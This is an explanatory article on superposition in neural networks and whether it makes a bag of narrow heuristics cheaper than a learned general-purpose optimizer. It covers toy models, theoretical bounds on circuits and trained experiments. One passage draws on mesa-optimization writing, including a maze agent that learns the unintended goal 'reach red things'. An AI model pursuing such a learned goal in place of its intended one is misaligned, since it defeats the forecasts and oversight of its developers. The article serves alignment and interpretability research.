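# Superposition and whether neural networks learn many narrow heuristics or one general optimizer

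## What does the argument from superposition claim?

Superposition occurs when a neural network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, by giving those properties overlapping patterns of activity. Researchers first took an interest in it because it makes networks hard to interpret, but it also bears on a dispute about whether training tends to produce many narrow rules or a single general method for finding good answers. The argument from superposition is that narrow rules take up less room in a network than they seemed to, so training has a weaker tendency to replace them with a general method.

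A neural network computes its output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. The weights and some added constants are the network's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. The neurons' outputs, called activations, change with each input. Parameters far outnumber neurons. For example, two neighboring layers of 1,000 neurons each can have a million weights between them. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training data. This is usually done by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change to each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers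 it.

### Two route planners

Suppose an engineer trains a network to give driving directions in one city. The network receives a starting point and a destination and returns a list of turns, and its loss is higher for slower routes. Two quite different networks could do well at this task.

One network stores thousands of local rules, such as that drivers leaving the station for anywhere in the north should take the iron bridge, or that drivers near the stadium should avoid the ring road. It works out the directions for each trip from the few rules that apply. The other network stores a map of the city and a search procedure that extends partial routes outwards from the starting point until it finds the quickest way to the destination.

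A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, which might be "the destination lies across the river." The network usually represents a feature as a direction in its activations, meaning a pattern of activity across the neurons in fixed proportions. A *circuit* is a part of the network's weights that carries out one identifiable computation. A *heuristic* is a circuit that gives useful outputs on a limited class of inputs, such as the rule about the iron bridge. The first planner is a *bag of heuristics*, meaning many heuristics whose outputs combine, with no single algorithm covering the task. The second planner is a *general-purpose optimizer*, one mechanism that takes in a goal or problem from a broad class and returns a plan or answer that scores well on it.

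That last definition follows *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, a 2022 post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth). The post has its own route-finding example, a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle. A good search algorithm solves smaller problems, such as getting to Sacramento or Portland, instead of generating complete routes and throwing out the bad ones. It uses rough guides like straight-line distance to decide which of these problems to work on. The same procedure then works for other pairs of cities. Straight-line distance is itself a heuristic in the everyday sense, so a general-purpose optimizer can contain some rules, whereas a bag of heuristics consists only of rules.

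*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, which can't be determined from behavior alone. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without running any search. Likewise, if a route planner that searches a map and one that follows a fixed rule both give the quickest route on every trip in the training data, their loss is identical. If a bridge then closes and the closure is marked on the map, the searching planner finds a way around, while the fixed rule still sends drivers to the closed bridge.

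### Superposition, sparsity and degeneracy

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case of superposition, in which a single number represents two features. The number goes up by one when the first feature is present and down by one when the second is. Its sign shows which feature is present, except when both are present and cancel out. If each feature appears independently on one input in a hundred, they cancel out on one input in ten thousand. Reserving the number for one feature would mean missing the other on one input in a hundred, so sharing is worthwhile when features are rare. *Sparsity* means that only a few of the many features or circuits are active on any one input. *Interference* is the error that one feature or circuit causes in another because they share neurons or directions. Larger networks have far more room for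 sharing, because a space of many dimensions contains an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions. It represented only the two most important features when the features were common, and more of them as they became rarer.

A neuron can respond to several unrelated things even without superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network can represent fewer features than it has neurons and still spread each feature over several neurons.

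*Degeneracy* is the freedom to change a network's parameters with little or no effect on its loss. Some degeneracy comes from the network's design. For example, in a network that replaces negative totals with zero, doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving all the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. Other degeneracy depends on what the network has learned. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) traces this kind to internal structure, such as neurons that always switch on and off together, or a layer whose activations vary in only a few directions, so that many of the weights reading from it have no effect. A more degenerate solution fills a larger region of parameter space because more of the nearby settings behave the same way. It is also simpler in the sense usually meant in this debate, which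 is having a short *description length*, the number of bits needed to specify a solution to the required precision. Parameters that can vary freely don't need to be specified, so they shorten the description.

### The argument, step by step

The argument draws on singular learning theory (a branch of statistics), AI safety writing about learned optimizers, and interpretability research. Someone can accept a premise from one of these areas without accepting the premises from the others.

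1. Training favors solutions that use few parameters or leave many of them free. Bushnaq and colleagues take this from singular learning theory, which predicts a bias towards degenerate solutions. johnswentworth gives an informal version: the fewer parameters a solution needs, the more of them can vary, the more of the parameter space it fills, and the likelier training is to find it.

2. One compact optimizer needs less than a large number of rules, so this bias favors the optimizer. Both Hubinger and colleagues and johnswentworth make this case. A list of every turn through a long maze has a long description, whereas an algorithm that can solve any maze has a fairly short one. Strong enough pressure for short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze solver, Hubinger and colleagues suggest, even if training only ever involves one maze.

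3. Superposition lets rarely active rules share neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can compute absolute values on features in superposition, and they proposed that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, constructed narrow networks that emulate wider sparse circuits. Sharing suits rare rules best; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that frequent features may need cleaner directions.

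4. A bag of heuristics is therefore cheaper than it looked. This is the join between the research on superposition and the debate about optimizers. It is an inference from the sharing of neurons, and no experiment on toy networks establishes it directly.

5. The preference for an optimizer therefore weakens, or reverses. Ivan Vendrov reached a similar conclusion by another road in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). Gradient descent, on this account, looks for the best approximate answer within a fixed budget of computation and memory. Search would use up part of the budget that could have gone into a better set of rules, so the result might well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics". Superposition plays no part in that reasoning. Vendrov later wrote, in a comment on johnswentworth's post, that its other arguments had made learned search seem substantially more likely,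 though the argument from compactness still seemed wrong.

6. Forecasts that assume a trained system has one learned goal are therefore less secure. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it is an optimizer, it may have acquired the goal of reaching red things, and a forecaster who knew this could predict where it would go once the doors were blue. A bag of heuristics may contain no such goal to discover. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that they assume search is enough to expect coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for them.

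The last step also depends on the idea that internal structure affects behavior outside the training data. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on alignment, defends that idea and concludes that standard testing alone cannot assure safety. For example, no test on ordinary trips would show which of the two route planners can handle a closed bridge.

The six steps combine three questions that need separate answers: what a network can hold, whether a bag of rules is simpler or more degenerate than a search procedure, and which of the two gradient descent finds. The fact that rules can share neurons concerns only the first question, and the answer to the second depends on how simplicity or degeneracy is measured. The theory behind the first premise describes an idealized learner that starts with a probability distribution over all parameter settings and updates it on each piece of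 data. As Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge, its predictions apply straightforwardly only at the lowest point of the loss. Real training usually stops short of that point.

### Cheap in what?

Much of the argument depends on the word "cheaper", which has at least five meanings here. The table applies each meaning to a route planner with 10,000 local rules.

| Cost | What it counts | Effect of letting the rules share neurons |
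|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Units in the network | Falls, as long as few rules apply to any one trip |
| Parameters | Weights and constants whose values matter | No saving on the weights that each rule itself needs |
| Description length | Bits that specify the solution to the required precision | No saving for rules with nothing in common |
| Weight norm | Overall size of the weights, from the sum of their squares | Depends on the layout of the rules |
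| Computing time | Arithmetic steps per answer, especially steps that must follow one another | Fewer operations in each layer, but no fewer layers |

The most serious gap in the argument as it stands is that superposition saves neurons, while the supposed bias in training concerns parameters or description length. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) separately analyze how few neurons a computation can use and how many parameters those neurons require. According to *Circuits in Superposition*, a theoretical post from Apollo Research, the number of small networks that fit inside a large one depends on their total parameter count, and their minimum description lengths still add together. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) corrected errors in the first post's mathematics but kept the limit on parameters.

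Superposition lets a network represent the rules with fewer neurons, but a defender of the argument needs a further reason to think that training penalizes neurons. If the argument is about parameters instead, the rules may have seemed to require too many only to someone who assumed that each rule had its own neurons, with all the weights attached to them. Sharing neurons removes those extra weights, but the network still needs parameters to specify what each rule does. An optimizer with a short enough description could therefore still need fewer parameters than the rules, though its description must include the map unless the input provides it.

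Weight norm matters here because many training procedures use weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. In the comments on johnswentworth's post, Vendrov argued that gradient descent with weight decay finds solutions with small weights, which need not have short descriptions. Vendrov reasoned that if it favored solutions that leave most parameters free, researchers should be able to shrink a language model like GPT-3 by a factor of ten or a hundred. In 2022, when Vendrov was writing, performance dropped sharply after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a solution with half its directions free would already be very degenerate. Free directions also need not line up with individual parameters, so a network may have many free directions but no parameters that can be deleted. Bushnaq had some mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions are nearly equivalent,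 but had not yet published it.

Counting computing time can reverse the comparison. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on description length to favor learned optimizers. They expect a penalty on time to disfavor them, because a system can save time by working out its heuristics in advance. The rule-based planner has an advantage in computing time even without superposition, because its rules can apply in parallel in one pass through the network, while a search has to extend many partial routes before it can give the first turn.

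## How many circuits fit into one network, and what does each cost?

The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number of circuits a network can run grows only with the square of its width. This matches the growth in the number of weights between two layers, because each circuit still needs its own parameters.

### Storing features

A layer with D neurons has room for at most D directions at exact right angles to each other. The more overlap is allowed, the more directions fit. The overlap between two directions of unit length is their dot product, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The dot product multiplies the two directions' entries neuron by neuron and adds up the D results. For random directions, about half of these results are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. The typical overlap is about 1/√D, or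 0.016 in a layer of 4,096 neurons, and much larger overlaps are extremely rare. A standard estimate guarantees room for at least 28,000 directions with no overlap above 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions, and at least 780 million in 8,192 dimensions, so doubling the width squares the guaranteed number.

A stored feature is useful only if later layers can read it. The simplest readout is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations that measures how far they point in the feature's direction. This sum also picks up a little of every other active feature. If 20 other features are active and each overlaps with the first by 0.1, the interference can total twice the signal.

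To keep the total error within a fixed tolerance when k features are active, each overlap has to shrink in proportion to 1/k. Random overlaps shrink only as 1/√D, so the width D has to grow with k². A width of about k² times the logarithm of the total number of features is enough, and Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a weighted sum cannot manage with much less, however the directions are chosen. Increasing the number of stored features from a thousand to a million therefore only doubles the required width, while doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples it. A decoder that searches for the sparsest set of features consistent with the activations needs a width proportional to k rather than k², but a single weighted sum cannot do that search.

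Exponential storage therefore depends on k staying small as the total number of features grows. If every feature is active on a fixed share of inputs, adding features also adds interference, and capacity rises only in proportion to width. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) estimates a capacity of about 27 features per dimension when each feature is active 0.8% of the time, which is the sparsity it gives for the small language model Pythia-410M. With 27 features per dimension, a layer of 4,096 neurons could store about 110,000 features.

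Networks can also remove some negative interference after it arises, using a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative totals with zero. Shi and colleagues give an example with three features in two dimensions, their directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the three readouts are 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLU turns these into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If all three features are equally active, however, their directions cancel out and the activations are the same as when no features are active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

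To remove small positive interference, a network can also subtract a constant from each readout before the ReLU, which pushes weak false signals below zero. The subtraction shrinks the true signals too, so the network has to enlarge its weights to compensate. Both methods rely on interference being smaller than the signal, so they work best when few features are active.

### What the toy models showed

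The compression experiments of Elhage and colleagues show when gradient descent uses this extra room. The network had to reconstruct a list of feature values from fewer dimensions, and errors on more important features added more to the loss. Without a ReLU on the output, the network learned only as many features as it had dimensions, and these were the most important ones, no matter how rare the features were.

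With the ReLU, the network represented more features as they became rarer. In one set of runs, 20 features had to fit into five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only when features were rarer still. A run with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave much the same result.

Elhage and colleagues studied a network with two features and a single dimension, varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second. Depending on these values, the network represented only the first feature, only the second, or both with opposite signs. The switch from one arrangement to another was abrupt. The researchers also calculated the loss of each arrangement directly and found the same kind of sharp boundary.

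When all features were equally important and equally rare, they settled into regular shapes. A pair of features pointing in opposite directions takes up half a dimension per feature, a triangle two-thirds and a pentagon two-fifths. The number of features learned rose in proportion to the number of dimensions rather than exponentially, which fits the calculation for features that are each active on a fixed share of inputs. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) likewise found, in another toy model, that the width needed to represent every feature rises with the average number active at once.

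Elhage and colleagues also found that networks tended to give features that often occurred together perpendicular directions, while features that rarely occurred together could share a dimension with opposite signs. If a network is a bag of heuristics, this suggests that the best rules to combine on the same neurons are those that never apply to the same input. For example, a rule for trips from the station could share neurons with a rule for trips from the airport, but two rules that both apply near the stadium would interfere whenever a trip went near it.

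### Computing with shared neurons

A circuit has to compute something new from a feature, not just store its value. Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value experiment was a first test of whether neurons shared between features can do this. Without sharing, each absolute value takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, so the network's 40 neurons could handle only 20 of its 100 input features. When the features were sparse enough, the trained network computed approximate absolute values for more than 20.

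Part of this solution was to make interference run mostly in one direction. One neuron reads feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −½, then writes to A's output with a weight of ½ and to B's output with a weight of 2, so each feature that activates the neuron produces the right value at its own output. Feature B adds only a quarter of its size to A's output, but A adds four times its size to B's. A second neuron cancels this large error by pushing B's output below zero when A is active, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

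Hänni and colleagues developed a general theory for features that are either present or absent. Their basic task is the logical AND, which is true only when two features are both present. In the route planner, for example, a rule might apply only if the driver is leaving the station and the destination is in the north. One neuron can compute the AND of two features, each equal to 0 or 1, by adding them, subtracting 1 and replacing a negative result with zero. Doing this for every pair among 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons.

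Their construction connects each neuron to a random selection of features and subtracts 1 from the total, so the neuron is active whenever at least two of its features are present, and its activity is the same whichever two they are. To read the AND of a particular pair, one averages all the neurons connected to both features. If both are present, every neuron in this group has an output of at least 1. If only one is present, a neuron in the group is active only when it is also connected to another feature that is present. When few features are present, this is true of only a small fraction of the group, so the average stays close to zero.

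With a separate input for each feature, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as the square root of the number of features. These results describe very large networks, and the factors they leave out can be enormous. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features the logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion. Using one neuron per pair of features would take about 500 billion neurons, so the saving is at most a factor of 20 before accounting for accuracy. At an error tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives 100 times as many neurons, which is more than one neuron per pair.

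When several such layers run in a row, each passes its errors on to the next. Hänni and colleagues add error-correction layers to reduce these errors by moving values near 0 closer to 0 and values near 1 closer to 1. With these layers, a network of width D can emulate a sparse circuit of width about D^1.5, but the depth doubles. A network 10,000 neurons wide could then emulate a circuit about a million wide, ignoring logarithmic factors and a penalty for the number of features active at once.

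They also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable. This suggests that training may need to change the weights only a little to reach such a solution, and *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a trained 50-neuron network that appears to compute 100 simple functions. But the random layer also shows how easy it is to overstate what a network computes. Nobody chose its weights to compute the 499,500 ANDs, and a later layer needs a separate readout, with its own weights, for each AND it uses.

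### A lower bound on parameters

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit work out how many parameters a network needs to compute a particular set of features and not some other set. They begin by counting. Suppose one fixed architecture must be able to put 1,000 features into any order, depending only on how its parameters are set. There are 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 possible orders, and each needs a different setting of the parameters, so the parameters must hold at least 8,530 bits. At eight bits per parameter, this comes to about 1,070 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of weights between two layers of 33 neurons each.

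The same reasoning applies to a list of ANDs chosen from all the possible pairs. If the list has m entries, the parameters must store at least on the order of m log m bits. With a fixed number of bits per parameter, the network needs about m log m parameters, which requires at least about √(m log m) neurons if the number of layers is fixed. Equivalently, a network with n neurons per layer can compute at most about n²/log n of these ANDs. The bound holds for any activation function and any pattern of connections between neurons. It also holds if the network gives wrong answers on a fixed fraction, below half, of the relevant inputs.

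The limit is nearly attainable. Adler and Shavit construct a network that computes any list of m ANDs with about √m × log m neurons and m × (log m)² parameters. For features in only a few ANDs, they give each AND its own random set of neurons and send both of its inputs there. Each active input adds 1, so subtracting 1 from the sum leaves a positive signal only when both are active. The next step averages over the set, removes small errors with a threshold and encodes the results again for the following layer. A feature in many ANDs would have to feed too many sets, so for such features the construction attaches the random sets to the inputs instead, as Hänni and colleagues do.

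This bound is consistent with the result of Hänni and colleagues, whose network makes all the pairwise ANDs readable with far fewer neurons. Shi and colleagues explain that "all pairs" is a single fixed task with a very short description, while an arbitrary list of pairs has a long description that the parameters must contain. For circuits of many layers, Hänni and colleagues reach a width of D^1.5, and Adler and Shavit reach nearly D². To explain this gap, *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) points to the threshold that Adler and Shavit apply after each stage. Shi and colleagues caution that exact readout cannot explain the whole gap, since the tasks also differ.

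A bag of heuristics is closer to the arbitrary list. Knowing the best bridge for drivers leaving the station helps little in finding the best way around the stadium, so the network has to store each rule separately. If the rules followed a common pattern, a network could use fewer parameters by storing the pattern, but it would then be starting to replace the heuristics with something more general.

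The theory covers only features that are either present or absent, and the network size required by Adler and Shavit's construction grows exponentially with the number of features active at once. Their strongest lower bounds also assume that the outputs must come in a fixed order. The bounds apply to an architecture that must handle every task in a family, so a single task may need far fewer parameters.

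### Fitting whole circuits into one network

ANDs are tiny circuits, but a heuristic may need several neurons in each of several layers. *Circuits in Superposition* extends the theory to small neural networks that perform arbitrary tasks, and describes how to combine many of them into one large network, provided that only a few have to run on any one input. The large network gives each small network a random set of directions, which overlap slightly with those of the others. It also uses many neurons to represent each neuron of a small network, so that their average is still accurate when other small networks are using some of them.

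This first version underestimated how errors build up across layers. A commenter on the post calculated that the noise matched the stated level after one layer but grew too much after that. A corrected construction from 2025 combines T circuits, each d neurons wide, into a network D neurons wide with the same number of layers. At most z circuits are active at once. The network has too few neurons to give each circuit its own, so the circuits share neurons as follows.

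1. The D neurons in each layer form d groups of equal size. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first group, the second neuron into the second group, and so on. Two neurons from the same circuit, which are often active together, therefore never share a network neuron.

2. Within its group, each circuit neuron gets several network neurons, all of which carry copies of its value. An embedding matrix for each circuit specifies which ones. The number of copies is the redundancy, S. Any two circuits have at most one network neuron in common within a group.

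3. An unembedding matrix recovers the circuit neuron's value by averaging over the S copies. If another active circuit is using one of them, the average is wrong by only 1/S of that circuit's signal.

4. The network's weights combine these operations for every circuit. For each one, they average the copies in one layer, apply the circuit's own weights and write the results to the copies in the next layer. Adding up these contributions over all T circuits gives the network's full weight matrix.

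5. The assignment of neurons changes from layer to layer, so that a circuit does not keep interfering with the same neighbors.

Most of the error comes from circuits that are supposed to be inactive. An active circuit writes its values to its copies, and inactive circuits use some of the same neurons. When the next layer reads an inactive circuit, it therefore receives a small false signal instead of zero. This leak is typically √(zd/D) times the size of a normal signal, or about 9% with D = 4,096, d = 8 and z = 4.

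An inactive circuit's weights are still in the matrix, so in the second layer they process the false signal that leaked into the circuit as if it were real, and write the result to neurons that active circuits may be using. Each inactive circuit adds very little noise, but there can be thousands of them. Their combined noise in an active circuit has a typical size of (d/D)√(zT), which grows with the total number of circuits and not just the number active. The first layer doesn't have this noise because the inputs can be arranged so that the circuits' first weights act on them without interference. An experiment with only one layer of computation can therefore miss the main obstacle to computation in superposition.

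The ReLUs limit the noise. Each circuit must be built so that a small false signal does not turn it on. A neuron that belongs only to inactive circuits then stays at zero, so noise passes only through the few neurons that active circuits use. Without this filter, the noise would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) in every layer, which is nearly sixfold for 16,000 circuits of the size above. With the filter, noise in the active circuits still grows, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of layers.

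Keeping the noise below the signal for every circuit on every input limits the number of circuits to about D²/(z²d²), up to logarithmic factors. A simpler argument gives the same formula. Each group has D/d neurons, which form about ½(D/d)² pairs. A circuit with S copies uses about ½S² of these pairs, and no other circuit can use the same ones, because two circuits may share only one neuron. At most about (D/d)²/S² circuits therefore fit. The redundancy S must also be at least about z. Otherwise, a circuit that shares a neuron with each of the z active circuits would pick up z errors of size 1/S, which would add up to more than a full signal. Setting S equal to z gives D²/(z²d²).

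### 512 circuits or 16,000

A network 4,096 neurons wide can fit 4,096/8 = 512 circuits, each eight neurons wide, if every circuit has its own neurons. If circuits share neurons and at most four are active at once, the formula gives 4,096²/(4² × 8²) = 16,384 circuits, with all constants and logarithms set to one. The table shows what each arrangement requires in one layer.

| | Separate neurons | Shared neurons |
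|---|---|---|
| Circuits | 512 | 16,384 |
| Network neurons per circuit | 8 | 0.25 |
| Weights that specify each circuit | 64 | 64 |
| Weights that specify all the circuits | 32,768 | 1,048,576 |
| Share of the network's 16.8 million weights | 0.2% | 6.25% |

Sharing neurons lets the network hold 32 times as many circuits, and each still takes 64 numbers to specify. When each circuit has its own neurons, only the weights between neurons of the same circuit are used, and the other 99.8% are zero. Sharing lets the circuits use those weights too. If interference did no harm, the limit would be 262,144 circuits, which together would have as many weights as the network.

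The figure of 16,384 is an upper limit, and a real network would probably hold far fewer circuits. Keeping one of the logarithms in the calculation lowers the limit to about 2,100. The rule about shared neurons also restricts how many copies of each neuron a network can have. With 16,384 circuits, the pair-counting argument gives a maximum of four, so four active neighbors could produce an error as large as the signal. *Rotations in Superposition*, a follow-up with a hand-coded network, used six copies, the most the rule allowed.

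The ceiling on the number of circuits also depends on how many can be active at once. It is 16,384 with four active, 4,096 with eight, and below 512 with 23, at which point giving the circuits separate neurons would work just as well. A planner that uses dozens of rules of this size on every trip would therefore gain nothing from this construction, even if it had thousands of other rules that rarely applied.

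Doubling the network's width to 8,192 quadruples the upper limit on circuits to 65,536, and it raises the number of directions available for storing features from 28,000 to 780 million. A layer can therefore store far more features than the network has circuits to compute or use them.

### No superposition in parameter space

*Circuits in Superposition* says, "There is no superposition in parameter space." A network cannot have more independent operations than parameters, even though a layer can have more features than neurons. As in Adler and Shavit's counting argument, this is because specifying an operation takes a certain number of bits, and only the parameters can store them.

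Strictly speaking, the limit applies to bits, but comparing parameter counts gives the right answer when the circuits have nothing in common and need about as much precision per parameter as the network can provide. A thousand copies of one circuit, or a thousand circuits that follow from a single formula, can be described in far fewer bits than it would take to list all their weights separately. In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) store many models in a single set of parameters and retrieve each one individually, which they attribute to capacity that an ordinary network leaves unused during training. This is consistent with the limit, because several models can fit into the same parameters if each needs much less information than the parameters can hold.

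The limit may help researchers who want to separate a network into its circuits. In the construction, the large network's weights are a sum of contributions, one from each circuit. Because there are no more circuits than parameters, these contributions need not overlap the way features in a crowded layer must. *Circuits in Superposition* suggests that if real networks have the same structure, researchers might be able to recover the individual circuits by studying how the loss changes with the parameters.

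The distinction between neurons and parameters also affects how much superposition saves the route planner. Suppose each of its 10,000 local rules is a circuit eight neurons wide and at most four apply to any trip. With separate neurons, the rules need 80,000 neurons per layer. With sharing, the formula gives a minimum of 3,200. A fully connected layer has 6.4 billion weights in the first case and about 10 million in the second, so sharing appears to save more than 99% of the parameters. But only 640,000 of the 6.4 billion weights are nonzero, and a short statement of which neurons belong together could describe the rest. The rules take about 640,000 numbers per layer to specify in either network. The argument about degeneracy therefore depends heavily on whether training favors fewer weights in total or only fewer weights that matter.

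Even so, using fewer neurons can save a great deal of computation. In a standard fully connected layer, the computer multiplies by every weight on every input, even weights that are zero, so 80,000 neurons would take hundreds of times as much computation as 3,200. Elhage and colleagues point out that other designs can avoid some of this waste. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks on each input. Because it can have more neurons for the same amount of computation, Elhage and colleagues expect it to have less superposition.

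## Do trained networks compute in superposition?

Researchers have trained small networks that compute more functions than they have neurons, but only on some tasks and with some losses. The evidence from large language models is indirect. None of the experiments shows gradient descent packing thousands of unrelated circuits, each several layers deep, into one network, as a large bag of heuristics in superposition would require.

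### Hand-coded rotations

Even a hand-built network falls well short of the theoretical limits at sizes that are easy to run. In December 2025, researchers wrote a network's weights by hand to test the corrected construction for combining circuits. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by the same angle in every layer, but only if its on-off signal is on. The signal prevents an inactive circuit from rotating any noise it receives and passing it on. Each circuit is four neurons wide, with two for the vector and two for the signal.

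A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for 250 of these circuits if each has its own neurons. The researchers fitted in 557, the most that their way of assigning neurons allowed with six copies of each circuit neuron. With up to three circuits active, the average circuit did better than guessing the mean answer for three of the five rotations. The worst circuits failed sooner. With one circuit active, all 557 beat the guess for two rotations. With two active, all beat it for only one rotation, and with three active, at least one circuit failed at the first.

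The theory's formula gives an upper limit of 15,625 circuits for this network when two are active at once. It leaves out constants and describes very wide networks, so a large gap is not surprising. But the theory also assumes that noise grows slowly, and that stopped being true here. Noise grows slowly only while it is too weak to switch on neurons that should be off. Past that point, those neurons add their own noise, which switches on still more neurons, a process the researchers called a "seizure".

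One of them later said that the theory worked when the number of circuits, multiplied by (d/D)², was below 0.004, where d is the width of a circuit and D the width of the network. For 1,000 neurons and circuits four neurons wide, the limit is 250 circuits, as many as would fit if they shared no neurons. If the same threshold held for wider networks, they would gain more from sharing. With 4,096 neurons and circuits eight neurons wide, about 1,050 circuits would fit, twice the 512 that fit with separate neurons but only a sixteenth of the theoretical limit of 16,384.

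These figures apply to one general-purpose construction. The researchers noted that a network designed only for rotations could use its neurons better. They thought extra layers for removing errors might keep the circuits working for longer, but that fitting in many more independent circuits would be very difficult.

### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

In 2025, a toy model seemed to show that training can find better arrangements than people do. Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons on a task they called compressed computation. The network receives 100 numbers, most of them zero, and must return each one plus its ReLU. A network that computed 50 of the ReLUs with one neuron each and ignored the other 50 would have a loss of about 0.083 per feature. The trained network reached about 0.06 and handled all 100 features in much the same way.

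Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to mixing between features instead. The model first spread the 100 numbers over 1,000 dimensions, along random directions that overlapped slightly, and a shortcut carried them past the neurons to the output. Because of the overlaps, the shortcut added a little of every feature to every output, so the neurons had to correct this mixing as well as compute the ReLUs. The mixing made some combinations of features matter more to the loss than others, and the trained neurons mostly covered the 50 most important combinations.

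When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. To test whether the network needed the mixing only at the start of training, they trained a network with it, then continued without it. The loss immediately rose to at least the level of the simple 50-neuron solution.

Changing the loss gave a different result. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the shortcut and replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error. One error of 1 adds as much to a squared loss as a hundred errors of 0.1. With the fourth power, the single error still adds 1, but the hundred small ones add only 0.01 in total. The new loss therefore favors a network that gets every function slightly wrong over one that ignores half of them.

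With about two features active at a time, the network trained on squared error learned half of the 100 functions almost perfectly and did not learn the rest. The network trained on the fourth power learned all of them about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the simple solution. Every other power tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, also spread the error evenly.

The researchers then found that the network does this by using a set of five to seven neurons for each feature. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these sets. A feature activates the neurons in its set, and its output depends mainly on them. When the researchers transferred the activity produced by one feature to another feature's neurons, the strongest output was always the second feature's. These sets resemble the random sparse connections that Hänni and colleagues proposed, although their theory concerns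 ANDs of features that are either present or absent.

This is good evidence that gradient descent can find computation in superposition. It is weaker evidence about a bag of heuristics, because the 100 functions are all the same function applied to different inputs. Given the set of neurons each function used, the researchers could rebuild the network with three adjustable numbers and only 13% higher loss. Computer-generated sets with little overlap worked just as well. The network therefore had 10,000 weights to store little more than which neurons each function used, whereas a network of local driving rules would also have to store what each rule does.

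Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, found a similar code in a network trained to report which few items from a large vocabulary were present. A Bloom filter records a set of items by switching on a few bits for each one. An item counts as present if all its bits are on, which occasionally gives a false positive when other items have switched on the same bits. The trained network also gave each item a few neurons and read the answer from their combined activity. Gibson did not fully explain the network and cautioned that the result is not direct evidence about larger models.

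Shi and colleagues conclude in their September 2026 survey that the solutions small trained models find depend on the architecture and the loss. Language models usually train on a loss that depends on the probability they gave to the correct next word or word fragment, rather than on squared or fourth-power errors. It is therefore unclear which of the toy results is the better guide to them.

### Dense circuits in the AND task

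Hänni and colleagues' task, computing the AND of every pair of inputs, lets us compare a theoretical construction with trained networks. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, usually with 1,000 neurons and three inputs active at once. Every neuron in the trained networks read every input and contributed to every output, whereas each neuron in the theoretical construction reads only a small selection of the inputs.

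Each neuron's weights took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. One has positive weights on both inputs, one has negative weights on both, and the other two have a positive weight on one input and a negative weight on the other. The network adds the average activities of the first two groups and subtracts those of the other two.

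Suppose each neuron also adds a constant of 0.05 before the ReLU. If neither input is active, all four groups have an activity of 0.05 and cancel out. If one input is active, the both-positive group and one of the mixed groups have an activity of 0.15, and these cancel out too. If both inputs are active, the both-positive group has an activity of 0.25 and the others have none. Multiplying the result by four gives 1, the correct value for the AND. Other active inputs add noise, but averaging over the many neurons in each group removes much of it.

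Newgas calculated that the dense solution is more accurate when few inputs are active. Each neuron is noisier than in the sparse construction, but each output can average over many more neurons. Weight decay also favors the dense solution because that solution uses many small weights. The networks used it even when they had enough neurons to give each AND its own. But once about 10 of the 100 inputs were active, training began to produce cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs and multiplying the sum by 0.4.

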